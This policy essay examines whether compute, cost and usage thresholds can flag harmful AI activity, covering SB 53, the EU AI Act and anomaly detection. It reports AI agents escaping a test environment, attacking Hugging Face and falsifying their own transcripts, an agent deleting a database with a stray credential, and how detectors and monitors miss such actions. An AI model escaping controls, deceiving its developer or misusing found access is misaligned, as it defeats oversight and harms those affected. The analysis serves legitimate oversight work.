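Discovering the HAWK attack cost $100,000, but using it again costs far less. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis) comes with a program that recovers the secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, within a few hours on one server with 96 processor cores. Renting such a server for that long probably costs tens of dollars. The program doesn't use a language model, so running it uses no tokens, and a trigger based on AI usage wouldn't detect it.

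HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version that the designers offered as a challenge. For HAWK-512, Straznickas and Weis lower the estimated number of elementary logic operations needed to recover a key from 2^150 to at most 2^108. That is a huge improvement, but 2^108 is about 3 × 10^32, so the attack remains impractical. Each use would take an enormous amount of computation, even if finding the method had taken little. Reusing a discovery takes little computation when it is something like a working program, a password or a software flaw that anyone can exploit in a few steps. For example, an attack that takes an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard.

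Despite this difference, cost signals can still be useful for discoveries. If one expensive discovery leads to a thousand cheap attacks, catching the discovery could prevent all of them. But the overseer has to see the work where it happens, recognise it as dangerous and act before the method spreads. Once the method is public, a cost trigger is too late, because later users need neither the capable model nor the 60 hours.

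Someone who already has access may not need to discover anything. According to the EBA and ECB, fraudsters manipulated the account holder into making the payment in more than half of fraudulent bank transfers by value. Breaking the bank's security would take rare skill, but the customer already has permission to send the money. Similarly, the PocketOS agent had access once it found a working credential. An agent with permission to release software updates to millions of computers would also have access, and it might make a catastrophic mistake in a single attempt, without any planning.

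The objection is probably right about attacks that start from outside and need a new method. It is much weaker for mistakes and misuse by agents that already have powerful access. Companies give agents this access because it makes the agents useful. How much catastrophic risk comes from each source is an open question.

### Low stakes and high stakes

How much a trigger's misses matter depends on how much harm a single action can do. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that we care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, developers can then correct it before anything irreversible happens.

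Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single decision can make to the expected outcome. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train the model on what has just happened, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the model's total result to stay within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

of what a model that did as its users wanted would have achieved. Suppose the constant is 1, a decision can lose at most $1, and the delay is 1,000 decisions. Over a million decisions the allowed shortfall is $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or only ten cents per decision, because √T grows more slowly than T. If one decision can lose $1 billion, the same formula allows a shortfall of $1 billion per decision over the first million, and the guarantee is worthless. The quantity to watch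 is ρ × k, the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it.

Checking a small share of actions works well when the stakes are low. If the company with a million actions a day has an agent that makes a $5 mistake in 2% of them, reviewers who look at a random 1% will see about 200 of these mistakes on the first day. The company loses $100,000 a day until it fixes the agent, but the loss is limited, and the reviewers can find the problem without catching any particular mistake. A 1% sample will probably miss a single deletion that costs $10 million, and the company may not get a second chance to learn from it.

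Reviewing individual actions doesn't make sense when the stakes are very low. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, covers payments with a median value of $0.007. A $1 human review would cost 143 times that much. Running the detector on the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. *Agentic Commerce Bench* concludes that a person should review an agent once enough evidence against it has built up, rather than review each payment. The cost of reviews stops being the main problem when the median payment is above roughly $0.50.

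The same action can be low-stakes for one party and high-stakes for another. A bank can treat a stolen €2,155 as part of its average losses, but the customer who bears the loss may not be able to. Decisions that are each low-stakes can also add up to harm. Christiano imagines a world where every big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great damage there if people didn't understand what the pieces added up to. The total cost of the pieces might be large, but it would look like the cost of ordinary work.

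### When cost does track harm

Cost is an excellent signal when the use of resources is itself the harm. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up a bill, a spending limit caps the loss. A limit also works for an agent that overloads a server, provided that it is based on the server's load rather than the agent's token use.

Cost is also a useful signal of harm when harm grows in proportion to the number of actions. If a model writes each email separately, sending a million scam emails takes about a thousand times as many tokens as sending a thousand, and reaches about a thousand times as many people. A limit on each account's usage then limits the damage from that account, although a scammer can open more accounts.

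When a harm depends on a new discovery, cost is an informative signal during the search if certain conditions hold. The search must be expensive compared with ordinary projects, and the overseer must be able to add up its full cost, even if the work is split between accounts or providers. It must also be true that nobody involved already has a finished method, or access that would make one unnecessary. If every later use is expensive too, as it would be for HAWK-512, cost remains a useful signal after the discovery.

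A company could also link cost to harm deliberately, by giving agents wide access only on projects with large budgets and close review. The dangerous projects would then be the expensive ones, and a cost trigger would flag them for review. But the access rule, rather than the trigger, would limit the damage on cheap projects, and the trigger would fail as soon as someone left a powerful credential where an agent on a cheap project could find it.

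## Compute and cost thresholds in law

The main laws on advanced AI use cost signals to define which developers and models they cover. Most use training compute. Some laws and bills also use the price of that compute, or the developer's revenue or research spending.

### What each law covers

| Law or proposal | Status | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission on other grounds |
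| US Executive Order 14110 | Biden issued it in October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| California SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training cost |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
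| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, later amended | Same compute and revenue figures as SB 53 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Bill | $100 million in spending in the past year and $5 million on any one model |

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market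 if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. The threshold for biology models was a thousand times lower, out of concern that a small, specialised model could help someone make a biological weapon.

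California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, added a $100 million cost test to the compute test. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further for some purpose) had a separate $10 million cost test. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the developer would calculate this cost from the average market price of cloud computing when the fine-tuning began. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a model needs more compute to reach the cost threshold, while a threshold set in FLOP stays the same.

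Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He argued in his veto message that focusing only on "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

A year later he signed SB 53, which regulates developers at two levels. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

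The heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections. Among other changes, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

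The California statute requires frontier developers of any revenue to report incidents. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, instead describes the whole law as applying to developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds.

New York and Illinois have since enacted laws similar to California's SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired the other two laws. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act relied more on cost. Its thresholds were about $100 million in training costs, or $5 million for some smaller models, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. New York gives developers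 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require federal testing of models above 10^26 operations. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer House proposals, both outlined on November 19. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act includes a national minimum standard and a new category of catastrophic risk from AI that builds its own successors. The other proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy.

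Michigan's bill counts the company's spending instead of FLOP. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the general case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggest a trigger of around $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. They argue that many of the risks come from how a company develops and uses its models, including ones it never releases, so the law should cover the company as a whole. A developer then couldn't fall outside the law just because its best model needed less compute than the last one, but a company that spends less than the threshold would still be exempt even if its model were dangerous.

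### Why legislators count compute

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds on practical grounds. Developers can measure compute as a single number and estimate it before training starts, so a law can require safety tests before anyone uses the model. Outsiders can check the figure, since a company that rents out chips knows roughly how much computing it has sold. Compute also correlates with capability, in that the most capable models have generally been among those trained with the most compute.

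SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the test is, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. Measures based on harm would do badly on all three criteria, since nobody knows in advance how much damage a model will do.

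*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the policy newsletter Transformer soon after the SB 1047 veto, makes a similar argument. It is about dangers that don't exist yet but might appear in the next generation of models, such as real help for an amateur trying to build a biological weapon. If the largest training runs produce these capabilities first, regulators can test every model above a certain size and restrict only those that do badly. They can raise the threshold whenever a generation turns out to be safe.

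The essay objects to the alternatives mainly because of their cost to small companies. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be ruinous for many startups, and most of the tests would find nothing. Other simple measures, such as a model's number of users or its effects on the world, are available only after release, which is too late for a danger that the law was supposed to catch beforehand.

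I think this is a good defence of having some filter that is easy to apply, and it answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure of risk, because a filter can be crude. But if a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer only pays for some unnecessary tests and paperwork, whereas the law may not require anyone to test a dangerous model below it. So the case for using compute depends heavily on how many dangerous models are below the threshold.

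*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by contrast, treats compute as one option among several.

The 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by experts Governor Newsom convened in 2024, sorts possible thresholds into four types, based on the developer, the cost, the model or its impact. SB 53 combines developer and cost thresholds.

### Capable models below the line

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which did worse on standard tests than Meta's Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion.

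The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in size because Meta trained Llama on about four times as many tokens. By the standard training formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP (3.5 trillion tokens) and Llama about 7 × 10^23 FLOP (15 trillion tokens). Llama, the newer model, was still better with about a fifth of the compute.

Better algorithms and data explain much of this. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Epoch AI researchers and their coauthors estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Suppose that rate had continued since the US order set its line of 10^26 in October 2023. Three years is 4.5 halvings, a factor of about 23, so performance that took 10^26 FLOP then would take

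10^26 / 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP

in October 2026. That is below even the EU's line. The estimate is very rough. The researchers' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives anything from about 7 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and they measured how well models predict text, which isn't the same as how dangerous they are.

Newer methods further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step, which can produce large gains for the compute used. A model can also do better by reasoning for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to its training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, so the new model gets some of the benefit of the compute used to train the stronger one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute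 for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about six months earlier. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

A strong model can be well below the legal compute thresholds, as DeepSeek-V3 was. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and with 37 billion active parameters that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models at the time, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or to prompt into breaking their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The danger in that case came from weak safeguards, which training compute doesn't measure.

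Biology models can be powerful in one field and useless in others. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP in 2024, ten times the US order's threshold for biology models and a hundredth of its general threshold. Researchers use such models to design useful proteins, and exceeding the biology threshold doesn't by itself make ESM3 dangerous. But a law with only a general threshold of 10^26 would give the government no reason to examine it. SB 53 has no separate threshold for biology and covers only models designed for general use.

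The most direct evidence about current models comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, most of them aren't "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold, and it could choose to cover the others in its published safety plan. But the law would encourage, not require, the company to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

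Anthropic supports a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a lower threshold would cover smaller firms. Forecasts partly support this objection. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning estimated that 103 to 306 models would be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% ranges). The lower threshold would therefore cover roughly twice as many models, though the number of firms would be smaller than the number of models.

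How much this would burden small firms depends on what the law requires. Under SB 53's structure, a small firm above a 10^25 threshold would have to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but only companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to produce risk plans and quarterly summaries. That seems tolerable for a firm that can afford such a training run. A federal law without a revenue test could be much more burdensome.

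Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a model capable of helping with a biological weapon doesn't become safer because someone has trained a bigger one. A moving threshold makes sense for finding new dangers when they first appear, but once a danger is known, the threshold for it should probably fall as algorithms improve.

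### SB 53 and the Hugging Face break-in

California's SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Judging from the law's text, the reason was something other than its compute threshold.

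OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train the models involved, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and, as the main one, an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which also recommends changes to SB 53, notes that public data don't settle whether the internal model was above or below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. If every model involved was below the threshold, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the incident, however severe it was. If any model was above it, the duty depends on the law's other tests. OpenAI's revenue doesn't matter, because the reporting duty has no revenue test.

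The reporting duty doesn't require the developer to have released the model, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Release matters for a different duty, which is to publish a report with a new model. So the fact that the model was internal should not have excluded the break-in from the reporting duty, though the law is less clear about a model that is still in training and hasn't yet passed 10^26 operations.

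SB 53's definition of **catastrophic risk** has a size test and a conduct test. The size test requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The damage can be to intangible property, which could include data. The conduct can be expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of the developer or user. The break-in fits the conduct test well because it was a cyberattack by agents that had escaped their test environment. But it fails the size test, since nobody was hurt and no known loss comes close to $1 billion.

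**Critical safety incident.** The law has four categories, and an incident has to fit only one:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

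The first and third categories don't apply because nobody was injured, and the second doesn't apply because the damage was too small. Only the fourth, which doesn't require any harm, might cover the break-in. The agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and from each other, and LawAI notes that some falsified transcripts of their own activity, which looks like deception of the developer.

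Accounts differ on why the fourth category didn't apply. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's exclusion is narrower. It appears only in the fourth category and covers an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and by KQED's account nobody had told the models to leave their test environment or attack another company, so the exclusion may not apply. LawAI puts more weight on the remaining condition, that the incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, because a developer can't be confident about whether an incident meets it. OpenAI could plausibly have answered either way.

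*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a November 2026 report from the state's Government Operations Agency, reviewed the law. When the governor's office announced the report, it did not say which test excluded the break-in. Under the statute's wording, the injury and damage requirements clearly rule out three of the four categories, and the fourth depends on a judgment about risk. The compute threshold may also have excluded the break-in, but only OpenAI has the figures.

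Replacing cost signals with harm may not be enough to fix oversight. Most of SB 53's incident definition is about harm, yet it failed to cover the break-in because it counts harm that has already happened. The break-in mattered mostly because of what the agents could have done with their access.

The European rules had a similar problem, even though their compute threshold is ten times lower. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the text of the AI Act clearly required this. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, and the break-in damaged none. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, when the agents' escape was already under way, and the internal model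 was never on the market.

### Proposals to change SB 53

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but called for a stronger version after the break-in. According to a summary by Cobo, a digital-wallet company, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. The monitoring requirement would apply directly to the break-in, since the agents were under evaluation when they escaped. But better monitoring wouldn't lead to a report to the state unless legislators also changed what counts as an incident.

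In September, Newsom ordered a review with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order asked the Government Operations Agency to recommend, among other things, a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control like the break-in. LawAI suggests making certain events reportable whether or not they cause harm, including a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. A developer can establish that such an event has happened without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI would also require reports of near misses.

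On compute, LawAI recommends attaching the reporting duty to the developer. A company that had trained a model above 10^26 operations would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. This would address much of the problem that McCandlish's statement exposes without extending the duty to any new firms. It wouldn't cover a developer whose models were all below the threshold.

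*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) goes further. It proposes state baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

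If "all AI companies" is meant literally, compute would no longer determine who has to meet the basic standards. The state would then face the problem Transformer described of imposing tests on thousands of developers whose models are almost certainly harmless. It could avoid this by keeping the basic standards light and using compute, or another filter, to decide who needs the expensive tests. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

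### What a perfect threshold would still miss

Even if legislators found a threshold that perfectly separated dangerous models from safe ones, regulators would know which models to test but not which of their actions to stop. A model's training compute is the same for every action it takes, so a trigger based on it flags either all of the model's actions or none. Flagging them all gives 100% harm-weighted recall but doesn't help a reviewer decide which actions to check first.

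The PocketOS deletion would have happened the same way whether or not Claude Opus 4.6 was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Above that threshold, Anthropic's duties would have been to publish information about the model and manage catastrophic risks. The deletion also wasn't a critical safety incident, since it injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk probably wouldn't cover even a mistake as costly as CrowdStrike's, made by an agent with permission to release software updates. The agent would have done its job badly, but it would not have helped with a weapon, carried out an attack, committed one of the listed crimes or evaded anyone's control. Some of the losses would also be lost business, which may not count as damage to property.

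Model-level rules can still make harmful actions less likely. If a required test showed that a model tends to use any credential it finds, the developer could correct that tendency before millions of people used the model. This would prevent more accidents than reviewing actions one at a time. But the damage at PocketOS also depended on how PocketOS and Railway had set up access and backups, and CSIS notes that the California and New York laws impose obligations only on model developers.

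## Detecting unusual usage, spending and behaviour

AI providers and their customers can track how people use a model without a law requiring it. Providers already measure every request for billing. Unlike training compute, these measurements vary by customer and by day, so they can at least show that something has changed.

### What the meters record

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of May 22, 2026. All four providers count the tokens the model reads and writes for each request, including those it uses for reasoning before it answers.

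The providers also set rate limits, which cap how fast an account can use a model. On Anthropic's lowest tier, a customer could make 50 requests and send 30,000 tokens a minute. Tier 4 allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens a minute. OpenAI moved customers up its tiers once they had paid set amounts, from $5 to $1,000. These limits protect the provider's servers and slow down abuse, but even 50 requests a minute adds up to 72,000 a day, and the PocketOS agent deleted the database with one tool call.

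Customers can control spending as well as speed. OpenAI offers spending alerts, and Anthropic lets a customer set a spending limit for each workspace (a separate area of the customer's account). An alert works only if someone reads it and reacts, while a limit stops the work automatically.

A company that runs its own agents can also measure how long each session lasts and count its tool calls. If a job that usually takes 40 calls has reached 1,000, the agent may be stuck in a loop.

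Companies that rent out AI chips keep similar records. Ansari's earlier *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what they already collect for billing and fraud detection, including the type of chip, the hours of use and the power draw. It also discusses Know-Your-Customer rules like those for banks, which would require these companies to find out who owns a customer, who runs it and what it wants the computing for. The revoked US executive order included an identity rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

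Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal compute threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. One A100 at full speed would need nearly 90 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a warning at a tenth of that threshold would come after about 9 million chip-hours. A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the work among several providers. These checks suit large training runs. Identity checks help investigators afterward, but a company can pass all of them and still run an agent that deletes the company's database.

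### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Token counts and rate limits are two of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy of ways to govern a model while people are using it. Ansari started with 27 candidates, kept those with both academic and vendor evidence (a documented gap in what vendors offer could count as the latter), and merged those that overlapped. Ansari rates each mechanism by how close it is to practical use.

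| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now (15) | Token counts; counts of reasoning and cached tokens; region tracking; account identity and request logs; signed tool calls; capability-test reports; citation logs; visible reasoning; access licensing; output filters; regional restrictions; rate limits; action permissions; sandboxes; off-switches |
| Near-term, 2 to 3 years (2) | Classifying work by which parts of a model are active; secure hardware that attests which model ran |
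| Needs research, 5 to 10 years (2) | Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an output; hardware-backed certificates for each output |
| Speculative (1) | Energy and cost monitoring for each request |

Only three of the fifteen deployable mechanisms, the two token counts and rate limits, measure or limit volume. The others depend on who makes a request and where, what the model produces, or what it has permission to do. So providers already have many options besides cost signals.

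"Deployable" means only that a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially, not that the technology would satisfy a regulator. Capability-test reports are rated deployable even though outsiders have to trust whoever wrote them. That rating relied partly on an OpenAI evaluation service that was due to shut down on November 30, 2026, so the May snapshot may already be out of date.

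The evidence is also thin in places. Ansari searched the vendors' documents for keywords without reading them in full, and the Amazon evidence comes from a single user guide of about 4,800 pages. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed on five and differed by one step on two. The weighted kappa is 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but changing one rating would move it by about 0.13. Some ratings are also hard to reconcile with each other. Ansari calls the mechanism for classifying work near-term, although providers generate the data internally and don't share it, but calls energy monitoring "speculative", although data-centre power meters already exist.

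The ratings cover only commercial services. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, no provider meters it. Ansari also warns that any mechanism that identifies powerful AI by its compute use will weaken as algorithms improve, a problem that legal compute thresholds already have.

### How anomaly detection works

Anomaly detection compares new activity with past activity to judge automatically whether a meter reading is suspicious. *LLM4Log* (2026), a survey of language-model methods for analysing computer logs, describes the usual process of dividing logs into sessions, converting each session into a form that software can compare, and computing a score or label.

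Suppose a company wants to flag unusual agent sessions. It has to choose features, the measurements that the detector will use, and it picks just one, tokens per session. It then learns the normal range from past sessions, which average 200,000 tokens with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they typically vary) of 50,000. The score for a new session is its distance from the average in standard deviations:

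score = (tokens − 200,000) / 50,000

A session with 400,000 tokens scores 4. If the company sets its cutoff at 3, a person reviews that session. A lower cutoff would flag more harmful sessions, but also more harmless ones.

Suppose an agent in an average session writes a 100-token command that deletes the live database. The command raises the session's score from 0 to 0.002, and the agent would have to use another 149,900 tokens to reach the cutoff. Adding other measures of volume, such as dollars, minutes and the number of tool calls, wouldn't help much, because one short command barely changes any of them.

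A detector can use the sequence of actions instead of the volume of usage. In the PocketOS case, an agent deleted storage with an API token from an unrelated file. That sequence is unusual, even though it cost little and would have involved an ordinary number of calls and model tokens.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also distinguishes detectors that judge a whole session from those that identify particular steps. When a detector judges only the whole session, the reviewer still has to find the problem. To prevent a deletion, a detector has to score that step before the command runs, but *LLM4Log* notes that log anomaly detection is usually reactive.

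### Tests on agents and security logs

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested detectors on recorded sessions of agents working with calendars, alarms, files, databases and web search. The main dataset has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker tampered with the input to a tool call, the tool's response, or both. Most of the detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as normal sessions, which gave them an advantage over pure anomaly detection, which learns only what is normal.

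One detector used only metadata: which tools the agent called, which calls were adjacent, a numerical code for each input and the length of each response. Its AUROC, the probability that a random attacked session looks more suspicious than a random normal one, was 0.64. Guessing would score 0.5. The same type of detector scored 0.917 when it used the text of the inputs and responses. Zavrak didn't test token totals or spending alone, but they probably wouldn't have done better, because the attacks mostly changed the content of calls rather than their structure.

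The best detector caught 92.7% of the attacked sessions and raised false alarms on 7.1% of the normal ones. On a second dataset, which had shorter sessions and subtler attacks, it caught 64.3% and raised false alarms on 27.4%. Attacks that changed only the input to a tool call were especially hard to find. Replacing one file path with another, for example, changes the text very little. In one test, a detector that used the text caught 21 of 57 of these attacks (37%), compared with 87% of the attacks that changed both input and response.

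These results may be too optimistic. All the attacks in the main dataset targeted a single model, so the detectors may have partly learned to recognise that model's style. The metadata detector's score also depended heavily on test design. It rose from 0.64 to about 0.90 when Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both the training and test data, because the detector could memorise which tools went with which task. Zavrak also cites an earlier detector for agent activity that raised false alarms on 66.7% of benign data. Zavrak's own detectors work only after a session has ended, which helps investigators but is too late to stop a nine-second deletion.

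*From Noise to Signal* (2026) tested a standard anomaly detector from the OpenSearch software on ordinary security logs, not on agents. The detector caught 13 of 51 anomalous scenarios and raised no false alarms in 24 normal ones. A Llama language model that read the logs caught 45 of the 51 and raised two false alarms. The sample is small, so a detector that raises false alarms in 12% of normal scenarios would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising none in 24.

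### Misuse that volume exposes

Volume signals are much better at catching people who need a lot of output. Distillation, for example, requires a large supply of a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still going on. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

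The totals are large, but they average only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily make. Anthropic says a typical prompt in such a campaign may look harmless on its own, but a pattern appears when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also had shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Volume revealed the campaigns only when combined with evidence that linked the accounts.

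Anthropic has since accused operators it links to Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations through Claude and kept the answers as training data. These conversations would be harder to detect from volume or repetition, since the prompts come from real people and presumably look like any popular app's traffic.

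Automated hacking can also be conspicuous. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. (The original figure was thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) Two requests a second would exceed the rate limit for Anthropic's lowest tier in Ansari's snapshot, but would be only 3% of the Tier 4 limit.

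Anthropic says only that it detected "suspicious activity", so it is unclear whether the request rate exposed the attackers. Volume could still be a useful signal in a case like this. The attackers had divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing, so a reviewer might have found nothing wrong with any single request. But the requests came faster than any human hacker could have made them.

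Anomaly detection suits stolen accounts because a thief rarely uses an account exactly as its owner did, but results so far are mixed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a customer's API key, which lets a program use the model and charges the owner, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A spending alert might have exposed the theft within days if the thieves' usage was large compared with the owner's. In another attack, the same criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An alert based on a daily total could easily have arrived after they had taken control.

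### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful, and its detector flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. Each day, the provider would get 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take more than a hundred people working eight-hour days.

The general formula is

share of alerts that are true = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

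where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful. Here b is only 0.00001, so the share of true alerts is about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. With a false-alarm rate of 7.1%, like that of Zavrak's best detector, there would be about 71,000 false alarms a day. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

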